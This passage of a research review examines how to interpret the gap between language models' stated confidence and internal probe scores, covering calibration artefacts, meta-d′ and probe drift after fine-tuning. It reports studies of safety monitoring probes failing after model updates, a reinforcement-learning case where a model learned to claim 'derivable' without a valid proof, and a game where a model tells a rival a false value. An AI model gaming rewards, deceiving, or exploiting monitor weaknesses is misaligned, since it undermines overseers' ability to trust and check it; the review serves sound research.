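Training helped model A more in raw change, but it seems to have helped model B more after adjustment for the starting gap. The raw change is how far each model's average gap fell, while the adjusted comparison is between the two models' final gaps on questions with the same measured starting gap.

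The adjusted answer is a poor guide to the effect of training if the starting gaps are noisy. A measured gap of 0.20 is unusually small for model A and unusually large for model B, so without training it would rise to 0.25 in A and fall to 0.15 in B. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, warn that this kind of adjustment can show an effect on change even when no true change has occurred.

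*On Lord's Paradox* (Holland and Rubin, 1983) accepts both statisticians' conclusions as descriptions. Determining what the food caused requires knowing what the same students would have weighed on another diet, but every student at Lord's university ate the same diet.

### What a control group adds

An experimenter can provide the missing comparison by assigning subjects at random. In a clinical trial, regression then affects the treatment and control groups equally on average, so the difference between them estimates the effect of the treatment.

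Small groups can still start at different levels by chance. Suppose one group of high-gap questions starts at 0.42 and another at 0.38, with the mean still 0.20 and the reliability 0.5. Without any treatment effect, they end at 0.31 and 0.29. If the first group was treated, its larger fall makes the treatment look helpful, while its larger final gap makes it look harmful. Clifton and Clifton recommend adjusting for the starting value in this situation, which correctly gives an effect of zero. Adjustment is safe here because the groups differed at the start only by chance, unlike Lord's men and women.

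Splitting questions at random has a drawback for language models, because training on one half changes the model that answers the other half. A better control is a second copy of the model, trained the same way but without the ingredient under test. Both copies can then answer the same questions.

Xi and colleagues' experiment has such a control. They trained copies of the base version of Qwen3-14B on the model's own reasoning traces and varied only the source of the confidence scores in them. One copy learned the probe's scores, another learned how often the sampled answers agreed, and the control learned the confidence that the original model had stated. Xi and colleagues then sorted the 1,000 TriviaQA questions into quarters by how far the original stated confidence lay above the probe's score. These are the average distances from the probe:

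| Source of the stated confidence | Quarter with the largest gaps | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Copy trained on the original stated confidence (control) | 0.588 | 0.21 |
| Copy trained on agreement between answers | 0.263 | 0.12 |
| Copy trained on the probe's scores | 0.164 | 0.08 |

Regression to the mean explains essentially none of the fall from 0.575 to 0.164, because the control's distance did not fall at all. Without the control, the fall would be open to doubt, since this quarter contains the most extreme gaps. If the gaps had a reliability of 0.5, regression alone would bring the 0.575 down to about 0.38. The control showed no such drop partly because Xi and colleagues averaged up to ten samples per question, which leaves little noise in the stated confidence. They also compared every copy with the same probe scores, so errors in those scores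 could not average out. A probe trained on other examples might give somewhat higher or lower distances.

The average gap over all questions also fell, from 0.20 to 0.08, in the copy trained on the probe's scores. Selecting extreme cases can't have caused this fall, because the average includes every question.

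## How do floors and ceilings distort the gap?

Confidence can't go above 100%, AUROC can't go above 1, and ECE can't go below 0. When many scores are close to such a limit, differences that would be visible in the middle of the scale no longer show up. These ceiling and floor effects can narrow the gap even when a model's reports are no more informative than before.

### Reports stuck at the top of the scale

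In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 TriviaQA questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and cutoffs in advance and avoided sampling noise by always using each model's most likely output. On average, 91.7% of the readable scores were 95 or higher, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a score below 50 in more than 500 answers.

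This kind of saturation limits how high the report's AUROC can go. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and states 95% confidence for 920 answers and less for the other 80. In the best case, all 80 are wrong answers. The other 220 wrong answers tie with every right one, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is (80 + 110) / 300, or 0.63. The seven models scored between 0.53 and 0.68. As long as a report is saturated in this way, changes in the gap will mostly reflect changes in the probe's AUROC.

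Cacioli also applied a screen adapted from clinical questionnaires, and all seven models failed it. The screen counts any confidence of 50 or more as high. A model fails if over 95% of its scores are on the same side of that cutoff, or if it gives high confidence to at least 95% of its wrong answers. The result depends a lot on the cutoff. A model that stated 95% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one would fail, although its AUROC would be 1. The share of scores at 95 or above is better evidence that these reports were stuck near the ceiling.

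The models' confidence still carried some information. Averaged over the seven models, it tracked how hard the questions were, with a correlation of 0.50.

Changing the format removed the ceiling but made some models far less accurate, which is a worse problem. When Cacioli asked models to give their confidence as one of ten worded classes instead of a number, most almost never chose the top of the scale. Five models that had answered 59–76% of the questions correctly now got at most 4.2% right. A team that looked only at the spread of confidence would have mistaken the new prompt for an improvement.

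Larger models tend to do better. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498 (chance level) for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. With the screen's cutoff raised to 90, 28 of the 33 models passed and four Gemma 3 models failed. The two studies' pass rates aren't comparable because the cutoffs differ.

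Twenty of these models had also taken a separate test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The rank correlation between the AUROCs on the two tests was 0.00. Gemma 3 27B passed the screen on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.565. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests used different questions as well as different formats, so format may not be the only reason for the lack of correlation. Still, a report that is stuck at a floor or ceiling in one format may be informative in another.

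Scores can also pile up at one value because of the script that reads the replies. In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530. Cacioli later found that the script had filled in 50 whenever it could not find a confidence score, which happened on 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. On the 518 answers that remained after exclusions, the AUROC was 0.800. A team that fixed such a script between two measurements would see the AUROC rise by 0.27, even though the model had not changed.

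### What a different rating scale does

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found similar clustering in six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right.

Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered GPT-5.2's expected calibration error from 0.08 to 0.05 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.11 to 0.08, while accuracy barely changed. A team that switched scales between two measurements could therefore report a narrower calibration gap for the same model.

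Much of that improvement may come from the bins. On MMLU, these were GPT-5.2's results with two ways of choosing ten bins:

| Scale | ECE, bins of equal width | ECE, bins with equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |

When each bin holds the same number of answers, the 0–20 scale's advantage shrinks from 0.028 to 0.003. A small shift in a bin's edge can move a large share of the answers into a different bin if nearly all the replies are 90, 95 or 100.

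When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the confidence scale, telling the models to use 60–100 with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the replies stayed near the top and GPT-5.2's ECE rose to 0.16. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies were clearly out of range.

### Probes near the top of AUROC

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, however much better it gets at separating right answers from wrong ones. A report with an AUROC of 0.55 can gain up to 0.45, so the gap may narrow simply because the probe's score is already close to the maximum of 1.

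One way to check is to convert AUROC to d′ ("d-prime"), which has no upper limit. It is the distance between the average score of right answers and the average score of wrong ones, in standard deviations. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, then:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The √2 appears because AUROC compares one right answer with one wrong one, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score.

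Suppose both signals improve:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Report AUROC | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| **Gap in AUROC** | 0.40 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Probe d′ | 2.33 | 2.66 | +0.33 |
| Report d′ | 0.18 | 0.36 | +0.18 |
| **Gap in d′** | 2.15 | 2.30 | +0.15 |

The gap narrows in AUROC but widens in d′, partly because the probe's share of wrongly ranked pairs fell by 40%, from 5% to 3%, while the report's fell by 11%, from 45% to 40%.

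The conversion depends on its assumptions. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives a version for unequal spreads:

AUROC = Φ((mean of right − mean of wrong) / √(variance of right + variance of wrong))

When the spreads are unequal, one can still convert AUROC to a distance in pooled standard deviations, but that distance no longer describes performance at every cutoff. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* checks for this by calculating d′ at each confidence level and looking for roughly equal values.

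Converting AUROC to d′ assumes that the scores are normal after some transformation that preserves their order, since AUROC depends only on order. That may be reasonable for a probe's scores. It can't hold for a report that gives 95% to nearly everything, because no transformation separates tied values, so d′ only restates the AUROC of a saturated report.

Neither unit is the correct one. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains, following earlier work by Loftus, that two influences can add up on one scale and appear to interact on another. If probe and report both improve and some gap remains, the gap narrows on some order-preserving scales and widens on others. If the report improves while the probe's score stays the same, the gap narrows on every such scale, which makes the narrowing much easier to interpret.

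Psychologists have mistaken ceilings for real effects before. In the attentional blink, people who watch a rapid stream of items often miss a second target that comes soon after the first. Some experiments suggested that a harder first target made the blink larger, but others found no such relation. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* compares the two groups and finds that the accuracy curves for easy and hard first targets converged near 100% in every experiment that found the relation, but stayed roughly parallel in the others.

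### An easier test

A model that always states 95% has no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its calibration still looks much better on an easy test:

| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 93% |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% |
| ECE | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a probe has an ECE of 0.02 on both tests, the ECE gap falls from 0.33 to zero. The same happens if the model gets better at the same test, because its accuracy rises towards a confidence that was always too high.

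Higher accuracy can also raise the report's AUROC. A new model may give lower confidence to the mistakes it still makes, or it may stop making the confident mistakes that pulled the old model's AUROC down. Cacioli separated these by taking questions that an older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 and looking at how its successor did on them:

| | Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 |
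|---|---|---|
| AUROC on all questions | 0.565 to 0.771 | 0.708 to 0.798 |
| Confident mistakes by the older model | 321 | 80 |
| Share the newer model got right | 82.6% | 35.0% |
| Change in confidence on those still wrong | −2.7 points | −7.9 points |

Gemma's AUROC rose more, but mainly because Gemma 4 no longer made most of the mistakes, whereas Opus 4.5 became less confident about the mistakes it still made. Some of that drop in confidence could be regression to the mean, since Cacioli picked these questions for high confidence. Cacioli did not select the newly wrong answers by confidence, so they don't have this problem. Gemma 4 gave its 32 newly wrong answers an average confidence of 90.8, while the later Opus 4.7 gave its 31 an average of 71.5. This difference supports Cacioli's reading that the Opus models got better at noticing their errors.

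### Too few mistakes

An easy test also leaves few wrong answers, and AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones. With 980 right answers and 20 wrong ones, there are 19,600 pairs, but they all involve the same 20 wrong answers, so one unusual wrong answer affects a twentieth of the pairs.

For scores that are normal with equal spread and a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is approximately √(0.047 × (1/right + 1/wrong)), where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of answers. With 1,000 questions, this gives:

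| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 0.014 | 0.77–0.83 |
| 93% | 70 | 0.027 | 0.75–0.85 |
| 98% | 20 | 0.049 | 0.70–0.90 |

The atlas shows the same imprecision in practice. When Cacioli split the results by subject area, the typical model made 20 errors in each area, and the typical 95% interval for AUROC was 0.20 wide. For GPT-5.4 on formal reasoning, the interval ran from 0.452 to 0.631.

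When a model makes few mistakes, the AUROCs of both its reports and the probe are imprecise, because both are calculated from the same small set of wrong answers. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* applies the usual formula for the variance of a difference to two AUROCs from the same cases. If both AUROCs are near 0.80 with 20 wrong answers, and the two estimates correlate at 0.5, the gap has a standard error of 0.049, the same as each AUROC. The true gap could easily be 0.01 or 0.19 when the measured gap is 0.10, so a fall in the measured gap from 0.10 to 0.05 would be very weak evidence that the true gap had narrowed.

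Too few mistakes in the training data cause a different problem. A probe needs examples of wrong answers to learn to recognize them, and with hardly any, it learns to predict that nearly every answer is right. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) trained probes on 1,000 easy questions, over 90% of which their models answered correctly. They then tested the probes on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Llama 3.1 8B got only 24.7% right. A probe that read the model's activations before it answered had an ECE of 0.728 and an AUROC of 0.550. It was slightly worse calibrated than a completely saturated report of 95% confidence on every question, which would have had an ECE of 0.70.

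In another comparison on GPQA, the probe's calibration got even worse when Hager and colleagues replaced training data that had 90% right answers with data that had only right answers. Its Brier score rose from 0.542 to 0.743. With the same change, AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.654 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but rose from 0.636 to 0.674 on GPQA.

To fix this, they made the model worse while collecting the probe's training data, for example by randomly switching off parts of its attention layers (dropout), and then used the probe on the undamaged model. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 combinations of model, test and reading position, mostly through better calibration. AUROC rose in six of the 12 and fell in the other six. The method may therefore improve a probe's probabilities without making it better at picking out mistakes.

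If a team refitted its probe on the same benchmark each year as its model improved, each new probe would have fewer of the model's mistakes to learn from. The gap could then narrow because the probe had become weaker.

### Separating self-monitoring from task performance

Psychologists have long known that confidence looks more informative on easier tasks, and *The future of metacognition research* notes that task difficulty affects even the AUROC of confidence. Maniscalco and Lau introduced a measure called meta-d′ in 2012 to address this.

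It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Here the d′ of the task measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of sentence:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences called positive, the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences called positive, and z is the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹.

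Now imagine an ideal observer that gets one noisy reading from each sentence. It answers "positive" if the reading is above a cutoff, and its confidence depends on how far the reading is from that cutoff. With no bias towards either answer, this observer would score as follows:

| d′ of the task | Accuracy | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

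The observer uses all its information in every row, and its AUROC still rises from 0.66 to 0.90 because the task gets easier.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the actual d′, and a value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answer. Suppose a model has a d′ of 3 on the task, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.80. An ideal observer would need a d′ of 2 to match that AUROC, so the M-ratio is about 2/3.

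*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether they were missing a "the". M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the AUROC of confidence correlated at 0.9 with the d′ of the task, so it mostly reflected how easy the task was for the model. In one comparison, Mistral judging speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging positive and negative sentences.

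The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, can slightly overcorrect for task difficulty. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people. From the hardest to the easiest version of a task, the AUROC of confidence rose by 2.29 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected more, with a fall of 0.58. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also finds that task performance heavily biases this difference score.

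The M-ratio also rose somewhat when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident. Its test-retest reliability across days was only 0.42, even with 400 trials per day. Low reliability matters less for comparing conditions than for ranking people, and Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials for each estimate.

Most studies of language models don't use two-choice tasks. Researchers can relabel open answers as right or wrong, but this may break the assumptions behind meta-d′, so some avoid it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to turn multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones.

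Papers can also calculate M-ratio differently. Dai and Wang report that the 0–20 scale raised GPT-5.2's M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. However, they calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence split at a threshold, whereas d′ normally comes from the answers themselves. They used two thresholds, and GPT-5.2's most common reply, 95, counts as high confidence at 0.90 but not at 0.95. Their M-ratios are therefore hard to compare with those of Servajean and Servajean.

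The M-ratio offers a second standard for both the report and the probe. It compares the report with the information behind the model's own answer, while the gap compares the report with a probe trained on labeled examples. A probe could have an M-ratio above 1, which *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) interprets as confidence carrying more information than task performance would predict.

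### Signs of each distortion

You can easily spot a saturated report by checking what share of replies fall at the most common value and at the extremes of the scale. The same check on the probe's scores shows whether the probe has learned to label almost everything as right. If many replies suddenly appear at a value the model rarely states, such as 50, the script may be the cause. When a probe's AUROC is close to its maximum, a gap that narrows in AUROC but not in d′ is a sign of a ceiling effect.

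The number of wrong answers is a better guide to an AUROC's precision than the number of questions. A test of 1,000 questions with 20 mistakes gives a less precise AUROC than a test of 200 questions with 80 mistakes. For a probe, the number of wrong answers in its training data also matters.

Separating results by difficulty shows whether an easier test explains the change. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and always states 95% confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 if half the questions are easy, but 0.09 if nine tenths are. The ECE within each group is the same on both tests, at 0.05 for easy questions and 0.45 for hard ones.

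When the model itself has improved, the groups can shift too, because questions that were hard for it become easy. Comparing the two versions only on questions that both got right or both got wrong holds accuracy fixed. Hager and colleagues did this with three models on MMLU-Pro, which left 780 questions that all three got right and 656 that all three got wrong. They point out that this probably keeps the easiest and hardest questions and drops those in between, where a good confidence signal would be most useful.

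## Does training destroy the internal signal or only move it?

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a probe that worked well before may work poorly afterward. If the probe's score falls, the gap can close even if the model's reports don't improve. The score may fall because the activations no longer carry the information (signal loss) or because they carry it in a form the old probe doesn't detect (representation drift).

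In a toy example, a hidden state has only two numbers. Before training, right answers cluster around (1, 0) and wrong ones around (−1, 0), and the probe reads the first number. Training then moves the clusters to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The clusters are as far apart as before, but the first number is now about 0 for all the answers, so the probe's AUROC drops to 0.5. It would also drop to 0.5 if both clusters had moved to (0, 0), where no probe could separate them.

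A smaller turn does less damage. If the scatter around each cluster is the same in every direction, the old probe's d′ shrinks by the cosine of the angle through which the clusters have turned. For a probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.95, this gives:

| Turn | Old probe | Probe trained afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30° | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 60° | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 120° | 0.21 | 0.95 |

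Past 90 degrees, the old probe ranks wrong answers above right ones.

Researchers can tell many of these cases apart by using two probes on the changed model. A frozen probe keeps the weights it had before the model was changed, and a refitted probe learns new weights from the changed model's activations.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Drift |
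| Falls | Falls as far | Loss, or a new code that this kind of probe can't read |
| Falls | Falls less | Some drift, and possibly some loss |
| Holds | Falls | The refitted probe has learned something else |
| Either | Rises | The information is easier to read, though the model may have had it all along |

### What two probes can't settle

A linear probe can miss information that is still present in a model's activations. Suppose two activation values were (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for right answers and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for wrong ones. The two values together would identify the outcome exactly, but no weighted sum of them could separate right from wrong. A refitted linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that training had destroyed the signal.

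Refitting a probe can also lead to the opposite mistake, because the new probe learns from new labels and may rely on a different signal. Suppose the old probe read something specific to the model's answer, and training erased it. A new probe could reach the same AUROC by reading how hard the question is, and the original signal would seem to have drifted.

Training also causes a problem for correctness probes by changing the model's answers. The model may now correctly answer questions it used to get wrong, so the probe has a different set of mistakes to find. The probe's score can fall because the remaining mistakes are harder to detect, even if the activations still encode everything they did before.

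Training a probe to tell one version of a model from another is also risky. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned five models once on correct answers and once on plausible wrong ones. Probes could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly in four of the five. But the fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, leaves a mark that probes detect with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 whatever the training data. Zolfaghari argues that this mark is largely separate from the effect of the wrong answers. Even so, the direction the probes found was nearly useless on reworded versions of the same questions.

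### Drift after ordinary fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of frozen probes. Developers might use probes like these to monitor a deployed model. They were trained to detect whether a prompt was harmful, involved high stakes, contained personal information, or was unsafe rather than merely similar to an unsafe request. Duan trained them at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and then changed the models in up to 12 ways, which gave 2,520 combinations of probe and change.

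Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43–54% of cases, while quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, did so in only 1–3%. Fine-tuning also left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Large drops were most common in probes for personal information, at 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that recognised truly unsafe requests. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to rewrite text without personal information.

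Refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases Duan checked. Duan also repaired frozen probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. All 111 probes that needed repair in this test met Duan's standard, which was to recover half the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70.

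That standard is lenient, but some of the repairs were nearly complete. Scores for the personal information probes had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the scores much worse. The recovery is better evidence of drift than refitting alone, because neither the map nor the frozen probe learns from new labels, so neither can pick up a substitute clue.

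*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same kind of drift in small models that were still training. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored all nine probes tested. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching or squeezing them in some directions, so the drift is not just a rotation of two clusters.

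Repair doesn't always work this well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. The same type of repair closed much of the performance gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one, but sometimes it stopped improving before it matched the refitted probe, or did worse than leaving the frozen probe alone.

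Duan's probes also had an easier task than probes for confidence. Personal information is in the prompt, which every version of the model receives. The prompt doesn't contain information about whether the model's own answer is right, so the signal for correctness may be easier to lose.

Evidence on truth is somewhat closer to the case of confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B, a base model trained only to predict text, with two versions trained further to follow instructions. Its simple truth probe is built from the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. The further training hardly shifted this truth signal. On six sets of statements, the base model's probe was always within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a probe built from the trained model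 itself, and it was slightly more accurate in eight of the 12 comparisons.

Du and colleagues found a different result for refusal when they looked for a direction in the activations that makes a model refuse requests. Adding the final model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. A frozen probe may therefore be reliable for one property and misleading for another in the same model. However, this test measured whether a direction changes behaviour, which is a more demanding standard than whether a probe can read it.

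In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Afterwards, the model was much less likely to admit that it couldn't answer a question. Probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, whether they were refitted to the fine-tuned model or kept unchanged from the original. About 60 steps of training on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the lost behaviour.

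Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to express what it knows about its limits but left that knowledge intact. The probes support the claim that the signal survived, but they were tested on FalseQA, where the unanswerable questions rest on false premises. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting odd questions, without detecting anything about what this model knows. The quick recovery is weaker evidence, because 60 steps might be enough to teach a model which kinds of questions to decline.

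### Scores that shift while the ranking holds

A frozen probe can keep its AUROC and still become a bad standard. Suppose training raises the weighted total behind a linear probe's score by 1 for every answer. The probe's score for York rises from 0.665 to 0.844. Its gap from the stated confidence of 85% shrinks from 0.185 to 0.006, even though the report hasn't changed and the probe ranks all answers exactly as before.

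Shifts like this happen in released models. Shire and Kim set the cutoff of a frozen probe for harmful prompts so that it flagged 1% of harmless ones, then applied the probe to a different public version of the model. In 18 comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in another. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the first nine comparisons, resetting the cutoff using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to the 1% target.

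*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports a larger shift after reinforcement learning. The model had to decide whether a conclusion could be derived from some facts and rules. Training rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, and under some versions of the reward the model learned to give that answer almost every time. In ten such models, a probe frozen before training still separated derivable from underivable puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. At its old cutoff, however, the probe labelled 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

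The AUROC shows that the distinction was still there, even though probe and model might differ little in accuracy on the underivable puzzles, because both now got most of them wrong. Using a frozen probe strengthens this evidence, since a refitted one might have found a new clue. Frozen probes won't always do this well, though. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi in which reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, while a refitted probe stayed as accurate as before.

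### Changes in how answers use the signal

When a probe's results hold steady, a change in the gap comes from the model's answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that further training can make a model either worse or better at using the same information in its answers. The study compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. One task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text.

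Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near chance or below it. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by a further 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), with declines in 14 of 18 comparisons, and this tended to widen the gap. The gap isn't evidence of privileged self-knowledge, since a classifier that only counted words reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages.

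The opposite happened with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes classified these as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. Here a narrowing gap would be real progress, because the answers improved while the probe's accuracy stayed high.

Laubrock also traced where the changes took place by copying internal states from one version of a model into another as both processed the same prompt. From the middle layers on, the states after the text or statement, where the model prepares its answer, carried the change, and the states of the text itself made little difference. In earlier layers, the text's own states contributed in some models, and strongly in one of the four tested on negated statements, so the representation had changed there too.

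Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 7B. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they ranked human and AI texts the wrong way round. These answers resembled the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news, which tended to get chats backwards even in models with no extra training. A frozen probe can therefore fail because the texts have changed, so a before-and-after comparison needs the same questions both times.

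*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed OLMo models through several stages of training. Each prompt listed several entities, each with its task, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-7B cut the number of wrong answers from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953. Later stages changed both figures very little.

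The higher probe score means that a linear probe could more easily read the correct pair at the end of the question. It doesn't indicate new knowledge, because the pair was in the prompt all along. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that the comparison doesn't establish at which stage the underlying representation formed.

In a separate run, Olmo-3-7B trained for 2,400 steps with rewards for writing code. Its accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while a refitted probe showed no detectable trend. This suggests the model had become worse at using information in its answers that the probe could still recover, though the amount of information may also have changed without producing a detectable trend.

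A model can also answer wrongly when its output scores contain enough information to identify the right answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which a model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, but the right answer can be worked out from B's score. On questions that a late version of Pythia-1.4B got wrong, they found that a classifier reading the final hidden state had no clear advantage over one reading the output scores. This fits Villuri and colleagues' finding that a misplaced cutoff can account for much of a gap.

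### Evidence of real loss

Loss of the internal signal has been harder to demonstrate than drift. The clearest case comes from Dingeto's work on systems that explain hidden states in words. One part of such a system describes a hidden state, and another part tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Users tend to trust the description if the reconstruction is close to the original. Dingeto tried to improve the match by training the model being explained so that its hidden states moved closer to their reconstructions.

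To see why this can erase information, split a hidden state h into u, the part that the reconstruction recovers, and v, the part that it misses. The squared distance between the state and its reconstruction is then:

‖h − u‖² = ‖v‖²

If the reconstruction doesn't improve, training can reduce this distance only by shrinking v. Suppose a state is (3, 2) and the reconstruction recovers only the first number, giving (3, 0). Training pushes the 2 towards 0. Once it reaches 0, the state and reconstruction match exactly, but if the second number recorded a fact from the text, the state has lost that fact.

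Dingeto tested this on small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the facts behind every hidden state were known. At every strength of the training pressure, the model lost facts that probes had been able to read, and freshly trained probes could not recover them. The model still predicted text as well as before, so its ordinary performance did not reveal the loss. Increasing agreement had removed the content that didn't agree, which is the danger in treating a smaller gap as a goal.

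Dingeto concludes that training destroyed the information rather than just moving it. Failed linear probes can't prove this alone, because information can remain in a form they can't read, as in the code with right answers at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The conclusion is still convincing because the training objective directly shrinks whatever the reconstruction misses. But the models were small, most results came from single runs, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use this objective.

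Ordinary fine-tuning may also make information harder to read. Dingeto trained models with an extra objective that kept chosen content readable by linear probes. After Dingeto removed that objective, the content became less readable within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Ravulapalli and Chadha also report a case in which probe accuracy fell during training with rewards for code, from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for the refitted probe.

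Refitting the probe removed about half of that drop. The refitted probe may still score lower partly because some of the information moved into a form that linear probes read poorly, rather than because it was lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha are therefore right not to attribute half of the drop to drift and half to loss.

When a frozen probe's score falls after ordinary fine-tuning, the evidence so far makes drift a more likely explanation than loss. Drift has been found in several model families after many kinds of training, and it is often reversible. The strong evidence for real loss comes mainly from small models trained on one unusual objective. These findings are a reason to refit the probe before concluding anything, but they don't rule out loss in a model that nobody has checked.

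### A probe that makes the truth look lost

The examples used to fit a probe can also make a signal look lost when it isn't. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell the value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't learn which of the two to detect.

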